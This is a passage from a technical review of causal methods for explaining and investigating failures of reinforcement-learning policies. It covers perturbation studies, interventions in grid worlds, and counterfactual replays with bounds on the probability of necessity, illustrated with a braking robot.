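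An exact summary may not exist, but the paper proves that one does for a narrower class of systems, with Gaussian noise and a reward measure that responds linearly to the noise and the shifts. In ten randomly generated systems of this class, the method came close to the known solution.

The guarantee does not cover the paper's robot experiments, because it requires shifts to every variable that τ uses, including the states, and the experiments shifted only the actions. Kekić and colleagues also conjecture that if the shifts never cover some range of values, infinitely many summaries can reach zero loss. The learned maps are therefore better treated as hypotheses to check.

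### What the method found in two simulated tasks

In the pendulum task, a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright. Each run lasts 200 steps. The researchers shifted the torque during the first 75 steps and explained the reward over the remaining 125. In the table-tennis task, a simulated arm with artificial muscles returns balls to a target on the other side of the table.

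| Finding from the learned maps | Evidence outside the maps |
|---|---|
| Pendulum policy A does better swinging clockwise from the right than counterclockwise from the left | Average reward of −28.01 from the right and −30.38 from the left |
| Pendulum policy B needs more negative torque | Recorded motion shows the pendulum tipping over in the positive direction |
| The table-tennis arm earns less when it swings forward too early | None reported |
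| Balls are harder to return near the table's outer edge or when they bounce close to the net | Positions of 400 missed balls |

The result for policy A is the most convincing. The task is mirror-symmetric and the starting angle is random, so comparing the two sides amounts to a randomised experiment. The averages on Kekić and colleagues' conference slides have standard errors of 0.04, so chance can't explain the gap. The asymmetry must come from the policy, although the comparison doesn't show what in its training caused it. The linear version of the method missed this pattern.

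Policy B lets the pendulum tip over at the top and then pushes it through a full turn to get it upright again, as the recorded motion confirms. The linear version also suggested more negative torque as a remedy. A more direct test would add negative torque near the top in new runs and compare the rewards.

The plot of missed balls is weaker evidence. More of these balls passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the side towards the table's outer edge. But the plot contains only misses, so it can't show how often the robot misses balls that fly high and wide.

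The early swing seems a physically plausible explanation, and the shifts did change the arm's motion. Delaying the swing slightly and counting successful returns would be an easy test.

For each policy, the researchers sampled 100,000 sets of shifts and ran each set 100 times. These ten million runs would be impractical on a real robot, taking more than three years at ten seconds each.

### What small shifts and a single summary leave out

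The size of the shifts is a compromise. If they are too small, noise hides their effects. In tests on artificial systems, the correct maps were harder to recover when the shifts were weak compared with the noise. If they are too large, the policy no longer behaves as it normally does. Kekić and colleagues chose the largest size that did not significantly reduce performance.

The results therefore apply mainly to behaviour close to what the policy already does. Suppose the braking robot normally uses 50% of its braking force, and its wheels lock above 80%. Small changes around 50% would show that harder braking leaves more room before the line, but if an engineer relied on that result and raised the force to 90%, the robot would skid.

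Because τ adds up separate curves, it also can't represent an action whose effect depends on another variable. For example, braking softly instead of hard raises the braking robot's overrun rate by 20 percentage points on wet floors and 10 on dry ones. If floor type and braking are independent and each evenly split, the best sum of separate effects puts the increase from soft braking at 15 points on both floors, so the engineer would not learn that the effect is twice as large on wet floors.

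The map ω has a similar limitation because it depends on the shifts but not on the state in which they occur. Suppose a pendulum tips left in half its runs and right in the other half. Extra negative torque might add ten points of reward in one half and remove ten in the other. The average effect would be zero, so ω would be zero for a shift that changes the reward in every run. The general framework allows several summary causes, but the training objective then needs an extra term to keep them distinct.

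Kekić and colleagues present the method as an explanation of a policy's global behaviour, so it does not explain why a single run went badly. For example, a bad run of policy A from the left might have gone just as badly from the right.

### Changing the environment

Shifting the actions shows which behaviour earns reward, but it may not show what the policy was responding to when it chose that behaviour. To find that out, an engineer can change something the policy might be relying on. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) does this with trained agents in small grid worlds, using a simulator that can rewind a run to any step, alter the scene and let the agent continue.

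In one test, a pill lies at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze, and the type of floor always matches the pill's side. Two agents find the pill nearly every time. The researchers then move the pill without changing the floor, and one agent still goes to the side that matches the floor. That agent had trained only in mazes where floor and pill matched, while the other had trained on all combinations.

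Another test gives the agent a cue at the start of a wide corridor and places the reward at the corresponding end of a junction. An agent without memory solves this by moving to one wall as soon as it sees the cue and then following that wall, so its position records which cue it saw. If the researchers push it to the opposite wall halfway along, it usually goes to the wrong end.

In the third test, one agent had trained with rewards only in the southern part of a room. It does well there but often fails when the reward is elsewhere. The success rates, averaged over left and right in the first two tests, were:

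| Change | Weaker agent, before | Weaker agent, after | Stronger agent, before | Stronger agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill moved independently of the floor | 99% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Agent pushed to the opposite wall | 98% | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Reward moved to the north of the room | 97% | 23% | 99% | 99% |

Before the change, the weaker agent in each pair looked almost as good as the stronger one, so ordinary runs would have given little warning. Each test changes one suspected cause and keeps the rest of the scene the same, so the tests also give evidence about why the weaker agents fail.

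A single intervention sometimes gives only modest evidence. In a further test, a red agent and a blue agent step left or right at the same time. The leader steps at random and the other agent copies it, except for a random step 10% of the time. Watching them leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 50%. Déletang and colleagues then force red to step left. If blue also steps left, the probability that blue leads falls to 36%, and if blue steps right, it rises to 82%. If blue followed red in three separate forced steps, the probability would fall to about 15%.

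The main difficulty is choosing what to change. Moving the pill shows that the weaker agent doesn't follow it, but doesn't identify the floor as the cue. Déletang and colleagues point out that finding the feature that misled an agent can be much harder than discovering that the agent was misled. A real driving scene has thousands of candidates, such as shadows, road markings and other cars. Kekić and colleagues' method doesn't require guessing the feature first, but it can only highlight variables that the engineers recorded.

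When no simulator is available, an engineer can perturb a model of the policy's behaviour instead. *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) fits equations to logged runs, changes one state variable slightly and calculates how much the action would change. For a policy that waters crops, humidity can affect the amount of water both directly and by changing the crop's weight, and the method counts both effects. The method needs no new runs, but it assumes additive noise and the user has to supply the causal graph. If the graph is missing an arrow, a variable's calculated importance can be wrong.

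### Asking an agent what its actions do

A robot may also fail because an action did not do what its operator expected. For example, a delivery robot might stop halfway through a job because it needs an empty gripper before it can lift a crate. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) recover such conditions by questioning the agent, which they call agent interrogation.

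Each query gives a starting state and a plan, such as "drive from A to B, then from B to C". The agent tries the plan in a simulator and reports how many steps it completed and the state it ended in. The method uses these answers to infer each action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform the action. Choosing the starting state intervenes on the preconditions, and choosing the plan intervenes on the actions.

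These interventions prevent a common mistake. If a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates, a method that learns from its logs may infer that a crate must be blue to be delivered. The interrogator can test the policy with a red crate and see that the robot delivers it. Logs that contain only successful actions cause the opposite problem, because they may never show what makes an action fail.

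Verma and Srivastava prove that the recovered model contains every true precondition and effect, and no false ones. They tested the method on ten standard planning problems. The smallest, with 3 actions and 5 possible conditions, took 17 queries, and the largest, with 10 actions and 100 conditions, took 535. The method also recovered the correct models of two simulated games that reported their states as images, after the researchers built classifiers to translate the images into conditions. A competing method that learned from random recorded runs sometimes got close to the correct model faster, but its accuracy rose and fell as new runs introduced false preconditions.

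The guarantee holds only if the agent's abilities stay the same, every relevant condition is visible and each action always has the same result. The braking robot doesn't meet the last requirement, because it sometimes stops and sometimes overruns under the same recorded conditions. The user must also list the possible conditions. If "the floor is wet" is not on the list, no sequence of queries can reveal that the floor matters. A list of preconditions and effects describes what the agent can do, but not why its policy chose a particular action.

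### What robust behaviour implies about causal knowledge

If a policy copes with many changes to its environment, its behaviour must carry information about how that environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. If an agent performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to the environment, someone who sees only its policy under each change can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward.

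The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Consider a monitor that must say whether a floor is wet, without seeing it, and earns one point for a correct answer. The floor is naturally wet 30% of the time, so the best answer is "dry". Now a technician wets the floor in a share q of the runs, chosen at random, and tells the monitor what q is. The chance of a wet floor becomes:

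P(wet) = q + (1 − q) × 0.3

An optimal monitor switches to "wet" when this probability reaches 0.5, at q = 0.286. An observer who doesn't know the 0.3 can solve the same equation for it, using the switching point. Changing other variables reveals the arrows in the causal graph. For example, if turning on a sprinkler moves the switching point, the sprinkler affects whether the floor is wet.

An observer gets only approximate answers from an imperfect agent. An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. If the monitor's regret is at most 0.02, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.271 and q = 0.300, and the observer's estimate will lie between 0.286 and 0.314. Doubling the allowed regret roughly doubles the error. In general, Richens and Everitt show that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the reconstruction may miss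 weak causal links.

The conditions of the theorem are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which set or alter a variable without regard to the others.
- The observer must know the agent's reward function and its policy under each change.
- At least some changes to the environment must alter the best decision.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on its way to affecting the reward.

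The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the rewards but never their average.

The last condition in the list matters most for robots. It allows tasks such as labelling an image, but excludes Markov decision processes, in which an action changes the state and the new state affects the reward. A robot that brakes changes its own speed, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also shows only that an observer could reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, not that the network stores one in any readable form.

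A related paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that an optimal agent that considers only the immediate outcome need not have learned how its actions change the state. A policy that reacts well from moment to moment may therefore contain no model of the environment to recover.

The paper suggests that engineers could use recovered models to debug agents. If the monitor switched to "wet" only at q = 0.375, it would be acting as if 20% of floors were naturally wet instead of 30%, which could explain why it misses wet floors. But the same late switch could also result from training that penalised false alarms more than missed wet floors. To tell these explanations apart, the observer must know which reward the monitor learned to pursue.

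## What would have happened if the policy had acted differently?

Perturbation experiments compare many runs, so they can't show whether the robot would have stopped in time on Tuesday if it had braked hard. Nobody can repeat that run with the same dust, load and floor. An investigator can only replay it in a model, and the answer may depend on a feature of the model that no amount of data can check.

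### Replaying a single run

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, use replays of medical records to work out how patients would have responded to other treatments. They follow three steps from Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden conditions and noise of the run from what happened in it.
2. Action: replace the equation for the action with the alternative action.
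3. Prediction: run the changed model forward with the inferred conditions and noise.

To try this on the braking robot, suppose the log records how far past the line the robot came to rest, with negative numbers for stops short of the line:

soft braking: distance = −3 cm + U

hard braking: distance = −8 cm + U

Here U covers everything that varies from run to run, including the floor. If U follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 12 cm, the robot overruns on about 40% of soft stops and 25% of hard ones, as in the coin-toss test.

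On Tuesday the robot braked softly and stopped 4 cm past the line, so U was 7 cm. If it had braked hard with the same U, it would have stopped 1 cm short of the line, since −8 + 7 = −1. If it had instead stopped 10 cm past the line after braking softly, U would have been 13 cm, and with hard braking it would still have stopped 5 cm past the line.

An ordinary world model can't do this, because it draws new noise for every simulated run. Lu and colleagues point out that an investigator can hold the noise fixed only if it is an explicit input. If the investigator simulates hard braking from scratch, the robot stops in time in 75% of runs, whether the real overrun was slight or severe.

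Usually the outcome doesn't reveal the hidden conditions exactly. Abduction then gives a range of possible conditions with probabilities, and the investigator runs the replay for each. WhatIf, the world model for robot arms by Yang and colleagues, has two networks that infer physical conditions. The planning network uses only the history before an action, while the replay network also uses the outcome. In their example, an arm pushes a red block into a blue one, and the blocks' movement gives evidence of their mass and friction. To replay the moment with a grasp instead of a push, the model keeps the inferred mass and friction but recomputes which objects touch, so the collision with the blue block may disappear.

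Because a learned model rarely reproduces the logged outcome exactly, Yang and colleagues use only the difference between two of its predictions:

replayed outcome = logged outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the logged action)

Suppose the model predicts that Tuesday's soft stop ends 6 cm past the line, instead of the logged 4 cm, and that a hard stop would end 1 cm past it. Braking hard therefore changes the predicted position by −5 cm. Adding this change to the logged 4 cm gives −1 cm, or 1 cm short of the line, which is correct. The model's 2 cm error cancels because it affects both predictions equally, but an error that affected only hard braking would remain.

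Yang and colleagues show that adding the average effect from the coin-toss test, instead of using the model, gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the effect between runs. If hard braking shortened half of all stops by 10 cm and didn't change the rest, the average effect would be 5 cm, which would be wrong by 5 cm in every run.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

The equations above assume that whatever lengthens a soft stop lengthens a hard stop by the same amount. Call this the parallel model. In a flipped model, whatever lengthens a soft stop shortens a hard one:

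hard braking: distance = −8 cm − U

A bell curve centred on zero is symmetric, so −U has the same distribution as U. The flipped model therefore predicts exactly the same spread of hard stops, with 25% overruns, and no experiment on the braking can tell the models apart. Their replays are very different:

| Logged soft stop | Hard braking, parallel model | Hard braking, flipped model |
|---|---|---|
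| 4 cm past the line | 1 cm short | 15 cm short |
| 10 cm past the line | 5 cm past | 21 cm short |

This example adds the robot's numbers to Yang and colleagues' proof that perfect interventional data may not be enough to determine what would have happened in a single run. Their proof uses two models. Under one action, the outcome is U in both models. Under the other, it is U in the first model and −U in the second. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both models, but the effect of switching actions is zero in the first and −2U in the second.

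More runs do not help tell the models apart, because each run uses only one kind of braking and the models disagree only about how the outcomes under the two kinds are related. Mueller, Li and Pearl make the same point about medical treatment. Even an experiment that records patients' characteristics in great detail can't show who benefits, since nobody can test both options on the same person.

Knowledge of the physics can help choose between the models when data cannot. A slippery floor lengthens both soft and hard stops, which favours the parallel model. But the flipped model can't be dismissed, because on loose gravel, locked wheels can dig in and stop a vehicle sooner than rolling ones.

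Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) warn in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* that the problem also affects neural networks trained as structural causal models. Such a network is trained to match the distribution of the data, which many different mechanisms can do. In their example, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome is U in one condition and, depending on the model, either U − 1 or −U in the other. Given an observed outcome of −0.3 in the second condition, one model puts the outcome in the first condition at 0.7 and the other puts it at 0.3. The models disagree even though the causal graph is known and there is no hidden confounder.

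Yang and colleagues add a round-trip check during training. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the hidden conditions from that prediction, and uses them to predict the outcome of the logged action, which must match the logged outcome. Both braking models pass this check. For Tuesday's run, the flipped model predicts that a hard stop would have ended 15 cm short of the line, which implies a U of 7 cm. With that U, it correctly predicts the logged soft stop 4 cm past the line. The check can therefore detect a model that contradicts itself, but can't determine which of several self-consistent models is right.

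### How far the test and the log narrow the answer

An investigator can calculate a range that contains the answer even without choosing a model. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. For the robot, this is the chance that hard braking would have prevented an overrun that followed soft braking.

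Take an overrun from the coin-toss test, and suppose the record says only whether the robot overran. Every run has a result under soft braking and a result under hard braking, although we see only one of them. Let a be the share of runs that would overrun either way. The test fixes the totals in this table but not a:

| | Hard: overruns | Hard: stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft: overruns | a | 0.40 − a | 0.40 |
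| Soft: stops | 0.25 − a | 0.35 + a | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.25. Hard braking prevents the overrun in a share of 0.40 − a, out of the 0.40 that overrun after soft braking. The probability of necessity is therefore between

(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40 = 0.375 and (0.40 − 0) / 0.40 = 1

The parallel model gives 0.375 and the flipped model gives 1, so the test data alone can't support a narrower range.

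In the fleet log, the controller chose how hard to brake using a friction reading that was not recorded. For an overrun in this log, the log alone gives a range of 0 to 1, but adding the test result narrows it. According to the test, always braking hard would cause 250 overruns per 1,000 runs. In the log, 500 of every 1,000 runs used hard braking, and 185 of those overran. So 250 − 185 = 65 of the 500 soft-braking runs would have overrun with hard braking.

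Of those 500, 120 actually overran. At most 65 of the 120 would also have overrun under hard braking, so hard braking would have prevented at least 55 overruns, a fraction of 55 / 120 = 0.458. It might have prevented all 120, if the 65 were all runs that stopped in time under soft braking. The fraction prevented is therefore between 0.458 and 1.

Tian and Pearl's general bounds cover both cases. In the robot's terms, the probability of necessity is at least

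[P(overrun) − P(overrun | do(hard))] / P(soft and overrun)

and at most

[P(stop | do(hard)) − P(hard and stop)] / P(soft and overrun)

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. For the fleet log, this gives (0.305 − 0.25) / 0.12 = 0.458 and (0.75 − 0.315) / 0.12 = 3.6, which becomes 1. The lower end is higher than in the test because the controller mostly braked softly on dry floors, where hard braking halves the overrun rate.

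The calculation requires the test and the log to come from the same mix of conditions, and the log to include uneventful runs. If the company keeps records only of incidents, the shares in the formula are wrong. *Identification and Estimation of "Probabilities of Causation" in the Presence of Confounding and Selection Bias* notes that earlier results for calculating such probabilities assume no selection of this kind.

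Tian and Pearl mention the usual legal standard, under which the plaintiff must show that the defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the injury. Neither range shows whether the robot's action meets this standard, because both include values above and below 0.5. A stronger effect would put the whole range above 0.5. For example, if the robot overran on only 15% of test runs with hard braking, the lower end would be (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.40 = 0.625. In a randomised test, the lower end exceeds 0.5 whenever the suspected action more than doubles the failure rate.

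### Recording more about each run

In a thesis on these bounds, Mueller (2021) finds that they are often too loose to be informative, and that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are often too strong to defend. Recording more conditions can narrow the bounds, as Kuroki and Cai (2012) show in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*.

If Tuesday's floor was wet, the failure rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give a range of 0.333 to 1, so knowing the floor doesn't help much. Suppose the test also recorded whether the robot carried a load, which it did half the time, and found these overrun rates on wet floors:

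| | Soft braking | Hard braking | Chance that hard braking would have prevented a soft-braking overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Unloaded | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 |

The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4. If the robot was loaded on Tuesday, the investigator now has a fairly precise answer. If nobody knows whether it was loaded, the separate results still narrow the range for a wet floor to 0.58 to 0.92. The load helps because it separates runs in which hard braking is much safer from those in which it is more dangerous.

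### Assuming that the noise works in one direction

Another way to narrow the range is to assume monotonicity, which here means that hard braking never causes an overrun that soft braking would have avoided. The share 0.25 − a in the table must then be zero, so a is 0.25 and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.375. For the fleet log it is 0.458. Tian and Pearl show that the values calculated under monotonicity are still lower bounds when the assumption fails, as it would if hard braking sometimes locked the wheels.

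Lu and colleagues use a related assumption that works for detailed outcomes such as stopping distances. They assume that, for any given state and action, the next state is a smooth, strictly monotone function of the noise. If more noise always means a longer stop, a run keeps its rank when the action changes. Tuesday's stop was longer than about 72% of soft stops, so the replayed stop is longer than about 72% of hard stops. Hard braking overruns only on the longest 25% of its stops, so the robot would have stopped in time. The method doesn't require knowing the true function or the distribution of the noise, because every monotone model that fits the data gives the same answer.

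The outcome must either increase with the noise for every action or decrease with it for every action, a condition that Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman include in their version of the theorem. In the flipped braking model, more noise always means a longer soft stop and a shorter hard stop. This model is monotone for each action separately, as Lu and colleagues' theorem requires, but it gives a different answer from the parallel model. Lu and colleagues suggest using networks with only positive weights, which avoids the problem by making every outcome increase with the noise.

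A more serious limit is that the noise must be a single number. For noise with several dimensions, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that a general method can build models that fit the data equally well but give different counterfactuals. Robots can easily have such noise. Suppose a robot brakes softly and stops 4 cm past the line. The cause could be a wet floor or a heavy load on a dry floor, but the log records neither the floor's condition nor the load. If hard braking would have shortened the stop by 2 cm on the wet floor and by 8 cm on the dry one, it would have prevented the overrun only if the cause was the heavy load.

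Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose estimating the worst-case error of a learned model's counterfactuals, since a small error may be acceptable. They found negligible errors for a model whose counterfactuals were identifiable and informative error limits for an artificial one whose counterfactuals were not. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) study mechanisms in which each outcome corresponds to exactly one noise value, given its causes. They show that counterfactuals are identifiable for three causal structures with hidden confounding.

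### The Gumbel-max model

Many learned models have a finite list of states with no natural order, so it makes no sense to say that more noise leads to a higher state. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how much the choice of mechanism then matters. In their example, a run ended in state 2, and an investigator wants to know where another action would have led:

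| State | Probability, logged action | Probability, other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One possible mechanism lays the states end to end between 0 and 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a point at random. With the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, so the other action would have led to state 3. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same point would have led to state 4. Both orders produce the probabilities in the table, so we can't tell from data which is right.

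State 3 is a strange counterfactual outcome, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from state i to state j only if the other action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Here the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the run would have ended in state 2 or 4.

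Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each state i a score and picks the state with the highest one:

scoreᵢ = log pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the state's probability and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. To replay a run, the investigator draws many sets of random numbers and keeps those that produce the logged outcome. The investigator then replaces the probabilities with those for the other action and sees which state results. In the example, the outcome is state 2 for 77% of the kept sets and state 4 for 23%.

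Engineers can apply this to any model with finitely many states, even after training. With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model gives 0.375 for the overrun in the braking test. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish their model from other mechanisms with the same probabilities, so the 77% above is less certain than it looks.

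### An implausible recovery that exposed a bad model

Oberst and Sontag use replays mainly to find cases worth checking. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with a model that had four vital signs and three treatments. Patients went home once all four signs were normal and treatment had stopped, and died if three signs were abnormal at once. The simulated doctor had full information and treated patients nearly optimally, apart from a random 5% of decisions.

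The researchers then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, learned a model from the remaining data, and used it to train a new treatment policy. The new policy scored higher than the doctor's on two standard evaluation methods, but it did much worse when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

They replayed each patient's record five times under the new policy. The average result was just as misleading as the other evaluations, but the individual replays were more useful. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended in a quick discharge. The model had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and the other three signs are normal, because it had no data on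 glucose and dangerous glucose levels were fairly rare.

This is good evidence that replays can direct reviewers to a faulty model, but not that the replays are accurate. The reviewer also needs information that the model lacked, in this case the glucose readings. A clinician reviewing a real patient's chart would have a harder job than Oberst and Sontag, who knew where to look because they had hidden those readings themselves.

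### Bounds over every compatible model

An investigator can calculate the range of answers from every model that fits, instead of picking one mechanism. Li and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, extend Tian and Pearl's approach to more than two actions and outcomes. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive simple formulas for the range at each step of a run when the transition probabilities are known and there is no hidden confounding. Without further assumptions, their range for the overrun in the braking test is again 0.375 to 1.

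They also offer two optional assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, applied to the observed outcome. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

- An outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than in a fresh run.
- An outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely in the replay than in a fresh run.

A fresh run with hard braking overruns 25% of the time, so a replay of an overrun with hard braking must overrun at least 25% of the time. This lowers the top of the range from 1 to 0.75. The flipped braking model does not meet this requirement because its replays of overruns never overrun.

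The Gumbel-max model can break the second part of the rule. In an example from Lally and colleagues, the logged run reached state 1 but could have reached state 0 or 2. From a different starting state, a fresh run would reach state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, so state 2 becomes more likely even though the logged run could have reached it and didn't.

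In the grid world, the ranges were more than six times as wide when the results of moves were more random. Randomness alone doesn't explain the differences between environments, though, because Lally and colleagues also describe the sepsis environment as highly random, and its ranges are fairly narrow:

| Environment | Average width, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
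| Grid world, fairly predictable | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Grid world, more random | 0.646 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 |

Lally and colleagues use the ranges to find actions that would have done well even under the least favourable compatible model. In all five environments, these actions had better worst-case results than those chosen with the Gumbel-max model. This is expected because only their method optimises the worst case.

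Another of their tests shows why replays are hard to validate. In the more random grid world, they estimated the average reward of a new policy by replaying runs of an old one. Both their bounds and the Gumbel-max model agreed with the true average. But any model with the correct transition probabilities should get this average right, because the errors in individual replays cancel. The parallel and flipped braking models would both pass such a test, even though at least one of them is wrong about what would have happened on Tuesday.

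### Replaying the run in a simulator

Abduction is easy if the failure happened in a deterministic simulator, because rewinding the run restores the hidden conditions exactly. If the simulator uses random numbers, the original and altered runs must use the same ones. Yang and colleagues plan to test WhatIf by copying the simulator's state and trying other actions with the same random seed.

Rerunning the simulation with the same seed may not be enough to isolate the effect of a different action. Most simulators draw random numbers from a single sequence. If hard braking triggers an extra sensor reading that uses one number, every later event gets a different number than it did in the original run, and the comparison mixes the effect of braking with new noise. Engineers can prevent this by giving each source of noise its own sequence.

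The result may also depend on an arbitrary programming choice. Suppose a simulator draws a number between 0 and 1, and the robot overruns after soft braking if the number is below 0.40. For hard braking, the programmer could make the robot overrun if the number is below 0.25 or, alternatively, above 0.75. Both versions give the correct 25% overrun rate for hard braking, but hard braking would prevent 37.5% of the soft-braking overruns in the first version and all of them in the second.

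A simulator that calculates stopping distance from friction, load and brake force gives a better-founded answer, because its noise represents physical conditions. But to apply that answer to a real robot, the investigator must find out what the friction and load were during the incident.

### Bad choices and unavoidable failures

An investigator may not have a particular alternative in mind and may simply want to know whether any other action would have helped. Yang and colleagues answer this by calculating the regret of a run:

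regret = average over the inferred conditions of (reward of the best alternative − reward of the logged actions)

The best alternative is the plan with the highest average reward under the conditions inferred from the run. The logged plan is among the candidates, so regret can't be negative. Yang and colleagues attribute a failure to a bad choice if regret is positive, and interpret it as unavoidable by any action if regret is zero.

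Suppose the braking robot earns 1 for stopping in time and 0 for overrunning, and can only brake softly or hard. In the parallel model, the soft stop 4 cm past the line has a regret of 1, because hard braking would have prevented the overrun, and the one 10 cm past it has a regret of 0. In the flipped model, both have a regret of 1. The same failure can therefore be unavoidable in one model and avoidable in another that fits the data equally well.

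For an overrun after soft braking in the coin-toss test, the regret equals the probability of necessity, which is at least 0.375 in every model compatible with the data. For an overrun after hard braking, the bounds on the chance that soft braking would have prevented it are 0 and 1, so the data are not enough to tell whether the failure was avoidable.

Regret is also calculated in hindsight. Hard braking may have been the best choice given what the robot could observe, even if it locked the wheels on that run. Zero regret applies only to the actions and the part of the run that the investigator replays. If the robot approached the line too fast, perhaps no braking command could have stopped it in time, even though slowing down ten seconds earlier would have prevented the overrun.

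Replays can also estimate the harm a change would do. Before making the whole fleet brake hard, an engineer might ask what share of all runs stop in time now but would overrun under hard braking. In the table above, this share is 0.25 − a, which could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Simulating soft and hard braking with separate noise gives 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%, but this assumes that the two results are independent. Yang and colleagues propose that WhatIf reject any change of plan for which this risk is too high.

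The WhatIf paper gives an experimental design but no results, so nobody yet knows how accurate the method's regret estimates are. The plan is to replay failed runs in simulators and count how often the action that looks best in hindsight would have reached the goal. The plan also includes a comparison of the estimated regret with the regret calculated from the simulator, and a logged policy that uses unrecorded information, which breaks one of the method's assumptions.

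### Long runs drift away from the evidence

Tuesday's run involved a single braking decision. Most runs involve hundreds of actions, and changing an early one takes the robot into situations that the log doesn't contain. The investigator has to decide how to choose the later actions in the replay. Repeating the logged ones might make the robot steer around an obstacle that it has already passed. Letting the policy choose new ones is more realistic, but the replay then depends on all of those choices too.

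The logged run may also stop providing information about the replay. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in the Gumbel-max model, which attaches a separate noise value to each possible next state. If none of the states the replay could reach next were reachable at the same step of the logged run, the log gives no information about their noise. The model then uses the ordinary transition probabilities, so the investigator is simulating a fresh run without realising it.

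Kazemi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only replays that can come back under the influence of the logged run within k steps. A small k keeps the replay close to what happened, but may exclude the actions that would have prevented the failure. They tried this in three simulated environments:

- In a grid world, the logged run fell into a dangerous square at step 3. With k at 6 or less, no replay did any better. With k at 7 or more, replays could reach the goal.
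- In an epidemic, the logged policy never vaccinated anyone. Vaccinating the only infected person at the start would have ended the outbreak, but the method allowed this replay only when the log no longer had to influence it.
- For sepsis patients, a k of 3 was enough to find the best treatment when the patient had neither died nor recovered. Runs that ended in catastrophe needed a much larger k.

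This is a problem for failure investigations, because the worst failures may need the largest departures from the log.

The logged run loses influence partly because of how the Gumbel-max model treats noise. Suppose the logged outcome had a probability of 0.40, and the replay could reach a completely different set of states, one of which has a probability of 0.75 in a fresh run. The Gumbel-max model leaves that state's probability at 0.75, but Lally and colleagues' bounds range from 0.375 to 1. So the logged run might still be informative, but the data can't show how.

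A model that represents lasting physical conditions can carry more information from the original run into the replay. WhatIf separates persistent conditions, such as mass and friction, from momentary disturbances. If the robot skids at step 10 because the floor is slippery, the replay can use the same friction at step 50, even if the robot has taken a different route over the same floor. But if a brief brake fault caused the skid and the model attributes it to friction, the error affects the rest of the replay.

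Uncertainty also accumulates with each step of a replay. If the chance of avoiding failure is between 0.9 and 1 at each of ten steps, the chance of avoiding it throughout is between about 0.35 and 1. A replay is therefore most reliable when the changed action comes shortly before the failure. If the decisive mistake came much earlier, engineers may learn more by testing the policy again from a similar starting point, although they would learn about such runs in general and not about the one that failed.

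## Which of several contributing factors counts as the cause?

Even a perfectly accurate replay of Tuesday's run might not identify the cause of the overrun. It could show that any of several changes would have prevented it, such as harder braking, a dry floor or a lighter load. Or it could show that no single change would have prevented it, because another factor would still have carried the robot over the line. To name a cause in such cases, the investigator needs a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event.

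### When a backup would have caused the same failure

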